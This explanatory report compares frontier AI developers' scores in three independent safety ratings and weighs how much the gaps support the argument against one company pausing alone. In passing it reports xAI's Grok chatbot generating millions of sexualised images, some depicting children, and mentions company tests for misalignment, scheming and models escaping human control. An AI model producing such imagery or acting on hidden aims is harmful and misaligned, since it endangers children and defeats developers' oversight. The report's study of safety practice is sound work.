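# How far apart frontier AI developers stand in independent ratings of their safety practices

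## What do the safety ratings measure, and what claim are they used to support?

AI safety ratings are scorecards on which outside groups judge how carefully AI companies manage the risks of their models. Three of them compare the leading companies: the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a California nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology; the risk-management ratings from SaferAI, a French nonprofit; and AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman. They cover frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable available, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They focus mainly on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control.

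The ratings are relevant to an argument about whether a company should ever pause its work. The argument is that company X is more careful than company Y, so the world is worse off if X stops and Y takes the lead. This requires a ranking of companies by how careful they are, and the scorecards provide one that the companies did not produce themselves.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic states the claim plainly in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk. It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went on without strong ones, the world could end up less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety work. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare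 for. Anthropic introduced the passage with version 3.0 in February 2026 and kept it in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, wrote more bluntly in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that it is not good to get "responsible actors to unilaterally slow down when others won't". When Karnofsky and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked out the idea of such policies in 2023, METR already warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead.

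Anthropic has changed how much weight its safety policy gives to comparisons with competitors. Its first policy, of 2023, let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Version 3 dropped the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund trace these changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. To apply the second version's exception, Anthropic would have had to judge its competitors' safety measures, as outside raters now do.

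Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writes that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and that it justified this by saying that competition meant keeping to the principle would not make the world safer. Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. Karnofsky answers that a company may be unable to show that its risks are low long before anyone can show that they are high, and that a company that paused in that "grey zone" would mostly look as if it were crying wolf.

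None of this is an argument against everyone pausing together. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause in the first half of 2026, though no company offered to go first. It also records that Google DeepMind's chief executive voiced support, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time.

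For the argument to work, X must really be more careful than Y, Y or a similar company must be able to take X's place at the front, and X must do more good by staying there than it does harm by adding one more strong competitor to the race. Ratings can help assess only the first condition. Even if X were far more careful than Y, a pause by X could still be right if Y were too far behind to lead or if the pause moved governments to act. But if the difference in care is small or illusory, the argument loses its basis.

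### Promises, conduct and results

Calling a company "careful" can refer to what it promises, what it does, or what happens as a result. A company can do well on one and badly on another, so it matters which one a rating measures.

Promises are the easiest to observe, because companies publish them. The main document is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A good framework works as a set of if-then rules. Anthropic's, for instance, covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. For these models, the company promises to maintain filters against dangerous use, bounties for people who find ways around its safeguards, and a set of security controls. *Evaluating AI Providers'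 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind SaferAI's ratings, adds that a framework should justify why these practices keep risk acceptable and commit the developer to pause if it cannot achieve the controls it needs.

Conduct is harder to see, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with, or itself carry out, things such as cyberattacks or weapons development. Some are question sets or simulated tasks, and others are human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause harm. The results can be unclear even to the company that runs the tests. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the weapons risk was low. Karnofsky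 writes that more than nine months later, after one randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Developers report such tests in a model card, or system card, which describes a model's abilities, test results and safeguards. The University of Cambridge reports in *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that developers had published agent-specific system cards for only four of thirty leading AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). Without a card, a rater cannot tell whether the company skipped the tests or ran them but did not publish the results.

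The argument against pausing is ultimately about results, but raters can't rank developers by their results on catastrophic risk because no developer has a track record of AI catastrophes caused or averted. Raters can assess lesser harms, such as how often a model gives unsafe answers on a standard test or how a company responded when its chatbot hurt someone. This is useful, but a company with polite, well-filtered chatbots could still be reckless about the models it uses internally.

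The AI Safety Index mixes all three kinds of evidence. It grades indicators in six groups, called domains. The safety frameworks domain covers promises, and the Future of Life Institute restricts the risk assessment domain to "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". The current harms domain covers results, mainly benchmark scores and, since 2026, serious incidents and military use. The other three domains, on governance, information sharing and preparation for extreme risks, combine stated policies with things companies have verifiably done, such as publishing research or signing a code of practice. SaferAI scores only promises. AI Lab Watch set out to use public information to evaluate what companies are doing against a list of what they should do.

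Even ratings meant to measure companies' conduct rely mostly on the companies' own descriptions of it. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Ratings also leave out some important practices. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a reader objected that Google protected its systems from intruders better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman, who launched AI Lab Watch, shared that impression but had found no objective criteria based on public information that would capture it. Strong security may therefore not improve a company's rating, even though it determines whether someone can steal a dangerous model.

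Ratings of frameworks can also err in the opposite direction, by giving a company credit for a commitment it did not keep. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

### The three raters

The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in late 2024, and its index page lists three further editions, the latest from July 2026. Staff gather evidence and send companies a questionnaire, and a panel of seven outside experts grades the companies. The institute, founded in 2014, takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, according to the institute's *Finances*. Its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift serves partly as an endowment. Musk paid for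 an early research grant programme. The institute spent about $46 million on all its activities in 2025. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral, a French developer, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to build in the safety controls they need.

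Siméon Campos founded SaferAI in 2023, and it works on technical standards and risk modelling as well as ratings. It published its first ratings in October 2024 and a second round in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports; the Future of Life Institute dates the latest update to July 2026. SaferAI at first graded companies out of five, based on everything they had made public, including model cards and research papers. It now scores only their frameworks, on a percentage scale, partly so that companies do not gain simply by publishing more. SaferAI discloses less about its funding than the institute does. According to a grant page on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, SaferAI could not publicly disclose a detailed list of its funders and described them only as institutions and private donors from the wider AI safety world. In its paper,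 SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write the framework it later scored.

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Stein-Perlman. He launched it on 30 April 2024 as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people" and asked readers to help find it an institutional home (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*). He released a rebuilt scorecard on 26 May 2025, but did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though he told a reader that the scores were much better than nothing (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*). The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that the site was last updated on 15 September 2025, so its scores do not reflect any later changes in developers' practices.

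All three raters share a funder, Jaan Tallinn, an investor and philanthropist who has sat on the Future of Life Institute's board since its founding and has donated to it. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* listed grants from Tallinn's money of $371,000 for AI Lab Watch and $311,000 for SaferAI, with part of the SaferAI grant conditional on matching donations. The same round included a recommended grant for the Oxford research initiative directed by Robert Trager, one of the index's seven graders. Mowshowitz, the critic of Anthropic's policy change, was among the grant evaluators. The shared funding means that the raters come from one fairly small community, whose members are likely to agree about which dangers matter most. It does not make the scores wrong, and nothing suggests that Tallinn influenced any of them.

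| Rating | Companies scored | Scale | Type of evidence | Latest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Zhipu (Z.ai), DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | Letter grades, F to A+ (0 to 4.3) | Public documents, benchmark results, press reports, company survey | July 2026 |
| SaferAI | Twelve in the 2025 paper: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA | 0 to 100% | Text of published safety frameworks | July 2026 |
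| AI Lab Watch | Seven: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek | 0 to 100% | Public information about plans and practices | September 2025 |

The ratings cover American companies much better than Chinese ones. All three include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and two include DeepSeek. Only the AI Safety Index scores Zhipu, a Chinese developer that now trades as Z.ai. SaferAI leaves Zhipu out because it has no published safety framework to assess. Zhipu promised to publish one at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had not done so, and the Future of Life Institute found none in 2026 either. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments and have no framework.

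These blanks are a problem for the argument against pausing, since a Chinese company is an obvious candidate for the rival that would take over. A company's lack of a framework may be telling, but it is not the same as a low score that several raters reached separately. Chinese developers also work under binding national rules that Western-style voluntary documents do not reflect, so the Future of Life Institute briefs its graders on those rules. Not every company in the index is a plausible leader. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies in April 2026, though it released a new model soon afterwards.

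### Four tests for a gap

Any scorecard will show some difference between companies, so a difference should pass four tests before anyone uses it to claim that one company is more careful than another.

1. The gap is large beside the rating's own noise. Every one of these scores involves judgement. The index averages the grades of experts who decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and Stelling and colleagues admit that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" addresses a criterion, a choice worth 25 percentage points on that criterion. If a different but equally qualified set of graders could have put Y above X, the order of the two tells us little.

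2. The gap lasts. The argument against pausing is about who should lead over the coming years, so a lead that comes and goes with each edition is not much use to it. Safety frameworks change quickly: Anthropic issued nine versions of its own between September 2023 and July 2026.

3. Other raters find it too. Agreement is worth most when the raters worked from separate evidence. Here they partly did not, since the index borrows SaferAI's indicators for its frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's records of published safety research.

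4. The gap tracks conduct. Companies with higher ratings should be the ones that keep their commitments when it costs them something, test their models before release and hold back when the tests go badly. A rating could pass the other three tests and fail this one, if what it reliably measured was the quality of a company's paperwork. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, even while its policy implied that it would.

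## How large are the gaps in the AI Safety Index?

In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, OpenAI came second, 0.38 points behind, and Mistral came last with 0.33. Whether the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is large depends on how the index turns evidence into grades and which practices account for the difference.

### From evidence to a grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute start with 37 indicators, each covering a single practice or fact, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. For this edition, they collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model cards, research papers, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question company survey. They put this evidence in a grading sheet for each of the six domains, with the nine companies side by side.

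The seven outside graders are volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Five are AI researchers, one is a governance scholar and one heads a youth advocacy group. Each reviewer covers the domains closest to their expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain. The risk assessment grade, for instance, is based on evidence from six indicators. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could let a missing biological test decide the grade while another treats it as one gap among several.

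The sheets describe what each letter grade should mean against an absolute standard, so in principle all nine companies could earn an A or all nine could fail. In risk assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art testing with independent review. A C means partial testing with little outside input and serious harms "mostly controlled", and an F means no credible assessment.

The institute converts the letter grades to points on the US college scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3, so a B- is worth 2.7. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

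The domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, so indicators in different domains can carry different weight. Governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, each governance indicator would be worth about 4% of the overall score and each information sharing indicator less than 2%.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which makes it hard to apply the first test for a gap, whether it is large compared with the rating's noise. A domain score of 2.3 could mean that every reviewer gave a C+, or that half gave a B+ and half a D+. Outsiders can't calculate a margin of error, but they can work out how much the grades would have to change to alter the ranking. Suppose five reviewers graded each domain. If one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter in one domain, its overall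 score would rise by only about 0.03. That could reverse a gap of 0.01, like the one between Zhipu (Z.ai) and Alibaba Cloud, but not Anthropic's much larger lead over OpenAI. To erase that lead, two of the five reviewers would have to grade Anthropic a full letter lower in all six domains.

A reviewer who is strict with every company has little effect on the gaps between companies. A bigger risk is that most of the panel shares a view about one company or one kind of practice, because averaging the grades would not remove that shared view. The institute acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting them choose their own weights conflicts with keeping the grades consistent.

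### The scores

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
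| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Google DeepMind scores 0.69 points above Meta, the largest gap between adjacent companies in the ranking and slightly more than the gap between first and third place. After a further drop of 0.44 points from Meta to Zhipu, the remaining five companies are within 0.55 points of one another.

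The scores are a better guide than the letters, because the institute appears to round the letters down. Anthropic is 0.04 points short of a B- and gets a C+, while OpenAI is 0.02 points short of a C+ and gets a C. Axios reported a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which makes the latter two look level although OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, and Mistral would be the only company with a failing grade.

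The institute reports some grades inconsistently. One passage gives OpenAI a C+ overall and another puts the highest existential safety grade at C-, but the score table lists these as C and D+ respectively. Rounding to the nearest grade in the text and down in the table would produce both differences, though the institute doesn't explain them.

### What separates the companies

In risk assessment, the main divide is between companies that test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results, and those that publish almost nothing. The reviewers looked at one flagship model from each company, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These three companies all reported tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic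 had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test how much its model could help with known weapons. OpenAI's tests included 350 unpublished questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, and its outside testers included the British and American governments' AI institutes.

Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, and the institute says OpenAI leads this domain. Another reviewer praised Anthropic's tests of autonomous research and scheming. Google DeepMind reported its results in slightly less detail. Meta's model, Muse Spark, also went through substantial internal and external testing, but the institute faulted Meta for leaving out tests of manipulation. The institute's grading sheet lists none for OpenAI either. Reviewers may have had good reasons to treat the two companies differently, but the difference shows how much the ratings depend on what reviewers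 choose to emphasise.

Further down the ranking, xAI reported some biological and cyber tests of Grok 4.1 but no tests of its ability to automate AI research. One reviewer said xAI's assessment had "gaping holes". Zhipu told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before release. The sheet records no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

No company reported a human uplift trial on the model under review, and none commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations. Companies with higher grades didn't always finish testing earlier. OpenAI completed its outside tests only after broad internal use of the model had begun, while Meta, according to the grading sheet, finished its tests beforehand.

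The top three companies are further apart on safety frameworks, where their grades range from B- to C. The reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. Anthropic names an officer responsible for carrying out the policy and promises a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. OpenAI has an internal safety advisory group, but its leadership can overrule the group's advice. Google DeepMind links each dangerous capability to a level of security against theft, but doesn't make clear who can stop a release. Meta gives measurable thresholds for some cyber risks but none for chemical and biological ones.

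The frameworks also set different thresholds for a disaster. OpenAI's covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's starts at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. xAI looks stricter on that point, but its framework doesn't tie its thresholds to particular safeguards or specify who decides whether to release a model. The other four companies have no framework of their own. Zhipu and Alibaba earned a D- partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

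The panel found little difference between the top four developers on commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still has the highest grade in this domain.

The existential safety domain covers how well a company has prepared for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three leading companies. The institute says these companies scored above the rest only because they had done more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers. The other six companies got an F. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", and several described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself. The evidence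 given to reviewers included some opinion, since the institute's grading sheet describes Anthropic as arguably "the leading driver of the superintelligence race".

Current harms is the domain with the most numbers, but they don't determine the grades. The sheet includes several standard safety tests, two of them from Stanford University. One measures how well a model avoids harmful answers, and the other measures how often it refuses requests that break laws or company policies. Google DeepMind and xAI have identical scores on both, 0.87 and 0.77 out of 1. They also tie on a third test, of general trustworthiness, and xAI does better on a fourth set from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Google DeepMind still got a C for current harms, while xAI got an F.

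Reviewers criticised xAI for the public conduct of its chatbot, Grok, which researchers found had made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children. Reviewers also cited lawsuits involving OpenAI and Google over suicides and other deaths. Meta had no results for Muse Spark on these benchmarks, so its D- must be based on other evidence. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety on Meta's platforms.

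The benchmark scores don't clearly explain why Anthropic received a B- and OpenAI a C. OpenAI scored higher on both Stanford tests (0.97 to 0.96 and 0.93 to 0.86), and Anthropic did better on the other two. The reviewers credited Anthropic with firm limits on domestic surveillance but criticised its military work, citing press reports that linked its model to a US strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement. Other companies also sell to armed forces, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic.

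Three of the four indicators in the governance domain concern whistleblowing, and the fourth is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies, but did not make the same complaint about Anthropic. They were most critical of Meta, for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging the company.

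In the information sharing domain, Anthropic is the only company that publishes both a full description of how it wants its models to behave and its system prompts, which are the standing instructions it gives a model before a conversation. OpenAI publishes only the description, and xAI has released some of its prompts. The domain also covers lobbying. Reviewers thought Anthropic was generally constructive about regulation and faulted OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and for its connection to a political fund. They also saw a gap between the public concern about AI risk expressed by Google DeepMind's chief executive and Google's political conduct.

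### Splitting the leads by domain

Converting the domain grades back into points shows where each company's lead comes from. In governance, for example, Anthropic's B is worth 3.0 points and OpenAI's C is worth 2.0, so Anthropic leads by 1.0. The next table compares three pairs of companies this way.

| Domain | Anthropic over OpenAI | Google DeepMind over Meta | Anthropic over xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
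| Risk assessment | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Current harms | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Existential safety | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Governance | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Total over six domains | 2.7 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| Total implied by overall scores | 2.3 | 4.1 | 12.1 |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by a total of 2.7 points across six domains. Governance and information sharing account for 1.6 of those points, or about 60%. Risk assessment and existential safety, the two domains most relevant to whether a company could detect and control a dangerous model, account for none.

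These figures are approximate because each letter covers a range of scores. The last row of the table shows the true total gap before rounding to letters, which is six times the gap between the overall scores. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it is about 2.3 points instead of 2.7. The zeros are also approximate, since companies with the same letter can have different scores. If the institute rounds domain scores down to letters as it does overall scores, a C+ in risk assessment can mean anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. The institute says OpenAI leads in risk assessment and Anthropic leads in the other five domains. OpenAI's lead in risk assessment and Anthropic's lead in existential safety must therefore each be less than 0.4 points.

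Under the same assumption, and allowing for rounding, Anthropic leads by at least 0.7 points in governance and at least 0.3 in information sharing. Together, these account for at least 1.0 of the 2.3 points, or over 40%.

The index supports the claim that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, but a large part of the lead comes from how Anthropic treats staff who raise concerns, what it discloses and how it lobbies. These things can matter for catastrophic risk, since an employee who feels safe to speak up may be the first person to tell the public about a dangerous model. But they bear on that risk less directly than testing models well and keeping dangerous ones under control. On risk assessment and existential safety alone, the grades give almost no reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI.

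Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is larger, at 5.4 points, and is made up differently. Risk assessment and existential safety together account for 2.0 points, information sharing for 1.4 and current harms for 1.3. The two companies are closest on safety frameworks, where they are 0.3 points apart, so the reviewers rate Meta's promises almost as highly as Google DeepMind's but its testing much lower.

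Rounding scores to letter grades is a bigger problem when comparing Meta with Google DeepMind. Their overall scores imply a total gap of about 4.1 points, so the letters make it look roughly 1.3 points larger than it is. Meta's scores must have been near the top of the range for their letter grades in several domains. In existential safety, Meta's F could be any score below 0.7 and Google DeepMind's D any score from 1.0 to just under 1.3, so the gap could be as small as about 0.3. A gap that small would fit the reviewers' remark that Meta had started to engage with frontier risks.

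Anthropic scores at least 1.3 points higher than xAI in every domain, and its overall lead of 2.01 points is equivalent to two full letter grades. Its overall lead over DeepSeek is slightly larger, at 2.19 points. No plausible reweighting of the domains would close either gap.

The order among the lower-scoring companies is much less secure. Zhipu is 0.23 points ahead of xAI overall, but its letter grade is higher only in current harms, where it has a C- and xAI has an F. xAI has the higher letter grade in risk assessment and safety frameworks. A reader worried mainly about catastrophic risk might reasonably rank xAI above Zhipu, despite its failing grade. The institute says that Zhipu's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than "independent safety leadership".

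### How high the best grades are

None of the 54 domain grades is an A. Six are B- or better, four of them Anthropic's, and 18 are Fs. No company has an overall grade above C+. Anthropic would need another 1.34 points to reach an A, more than three times its lead over OpenAI.

The contrast is sharpest in existential safety, where the highest grade is a D+, held by Anthropic and OpenAI. Even a score at the top of the D+ range is closer to zero than to an A. In the panel's view, a company can have the best grade in this area and still have no credible plan for controlling the systems it is trying to build.

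This matters for the argument against pausing alone, which depends on the careful company making a real difference to safety by staying at the front. A large gap between two companies could mean that one is safe and the other isn't, or that one is less inadequate. On extreme risks, these grades fit the second description. A somewhat better chance of catching a dangerous model could still matter a lot, but the reviewers did not conclude that any company was safe enough to trust with the lead.

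In its findings on risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute reports a criticism of "safety-washing", which means marketing a product as safer than the evidence supports. One reviewer on the panel thought companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and didn't explain how they chose which risks to test. The institute says this invites the charge that companies are "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks are "marginal", a term it doesn't quantify.

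The top three companies' grades support this remark. All three have a C+ in risk assessment, and their existential safety grades are within 0.3 points of one another. The remark is harder to apply to all nine companies. In risk assessment, the leaders' C+ is 2.3 points above an F, and that gap reflects a real difference between companies that report extensive tests for weapons and cyber risks and companies that report none.

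## How large are the gaps in SaferAI's risk-management ratings?

In SaferAI's December 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. SaferAI assesses only the developers' safety frameworks, so its ratings measure what they promise to do. The ratings are easier to check than the grades in the AI Safety Index because SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score.

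### From framework text to a percentage

In the December paper, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from a scheme that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and co-authors built by combining practices from nuclear power, aviation and banking with newer ones from AI. Under the scheme, a company should decide in advance how much risk it will accept, watch for measurable signs that it is nearing that limit, and attach a safeguard to each sign.

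The criteria fall into four dimensions, which count equally:

- Risk identification covers whether a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the company's limits: the most risk it will accept, the test results that signal danger, and the level of protection it must then have in place.
- Risk treatment covers the protections themselves, such as security against theft and filters against misuse, and the checks that they still work.
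- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

OpenAI's framework has an unusually precise danger signal for AI that improves itself. The signal is met if a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and progress continues at that rate for several months. Most companies use undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds. For full marks, a company would also have to show that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below its stated limit, and no company scored above 50% on that.

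SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% means it addresses the subject partially, 50% moderately, and 100% to the highest possible standard. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

One SaferAI researcher first scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency across companies and sound reasoning, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This kind of review can catch mistakes, but it is a weaker test than having two people score the same framework separately, because the reviewers started from someone else's numbers. The paper's description of the process gives no rate of agreement between scorers. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the paper provides a quotation,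 an explanation and a suggested improvement, so an outsider can dispute any score.

### One criterion, two companies

One criterion is whether a company states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% on this criterion and Google DeepMind 10%.

Meta's framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each area of risk. One cyber outcome is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Meta doesn't say how likely such an outcome would have to be before the company stopped, but readers can at least tell what it is trying to avoid.

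In its framework, Google DeepMind says its capability thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but it doesn't define "heightened" or "severe". It calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and declines to attach any explicit standard of acceptable risk to them.

The difference in wording is real and the scores seem reasonable, but their effect on the ranking is surprisingly large. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a sheet that reproduces SaferAI's scores from earlier that year, this criterion counts for about 2.3% of the overall score, so a 65-point gap on it is worth 1.5 points overall. Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point. If Google DeepMind had published a list of outcomes as good as Meta's, it would have finished ahead without testing or securing its models any differently.

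### From October 2024 to July 2025

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered six companies on its older five-point scale. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, a 2024 article in TIME, reported that the researchers looked at red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws) and at each company's plans for modelling threats and reducing risk. Anthropic ranked first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received "weak" ratings, Meta and Mistral received "very weak" ratings, and xAI scored zero.

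In July 2025, SaferAI rated Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. xAI had published a draft framework in February, so SaferAI now had a document to score. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores had fallen since the first round, and OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind.

Those falls are at least partly due to SaferAI no longer counting model cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues defend the change by arguing that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a paper may describe something a company did once. They give the example of Anthropic, which described open-ended searches for unknown harms in a 2022 paper. They argue that if Anthropic's current framework doesn't promise such searches, it is unclear whether the company still does them.

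The new method was likely to lower the ratings of companies that had published a lot of safety research. In 2025, Campos gave this kind of explanation for Google DeepMind's rating, saying the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

Anthropic's policy also changed. The TIME article appeared just after California's governor vetoed an AI bill at the end of September 2024, so the first ratings probably assessed the original 2023 policy. Anthropic introduced version 2.0 on 15 October 2024 and had reached version 2.2 by May 2025. The second version widened an exception that applies when competitors lack equivalent protections. SaferAI marks down such clauses because they let one company's lower standards pull down another's, so some of the fall in Anthropic's rating may reflect weaker promises. Because the scale, the evidence and the policy all changed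 between the two rounds, the fall is poor evidence that Anthropic had become less careful.

### What moved between July and December 2025

The two later rounds are easier to compare because both used the same percentage scale and covered only frameworks. The Summer 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index reproduced SaferAI's scores for five companies in detail. Each cell in the next table gives the July score, then the December score.

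| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35 → 34% | 28 → 26% | 26 → 21% | 40 → 41% | 48 → 49% |
| OpenAI | 33 → 33% | 27 → 32% | 34 → 28% | 36 → 38% | 38 → 35% |
| Meta | 22 → 21% | 33 → 23% | 36 → 27% | 19 → 20% | 15 → 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20 → 20% | 17 → 22% | 31 → 21% | 23 → 27% | 16 → 11% |
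| xAI | 18 → 16% | 5 → 22% | 31 → 21% | 18 → 5% | 23 → 16% |

The July figures are not fully consistent. For example, Meta's four dimension scores average 26%, but SaferAI announced 22%. The two sets of figures may come from slightly different stages of SaferAI's work. A four-point discrepancy within one month suggests that small gaps between developers are weak evidence of a real difference.

Some of OpenAI's scores changed between the two rounds even though its framework did not, so the changes must come from the scorers. The framework dates from April 2025, before both rounds, and was still in force in mid-2026. OpenAI's overall score stayed at 33%, but its score for risk analysis fell by six points and its score for risk identification rose by five. Its score for describing danger thresholds in words fell from 90% to 50%, while its score for a policy of halting work when safeguards fall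 short rose from 25% to 50%. Stelling and colleagues say they kept their method fixed, but that whenever a company updated its framework, they reviewed the other companies' scores for consistency.

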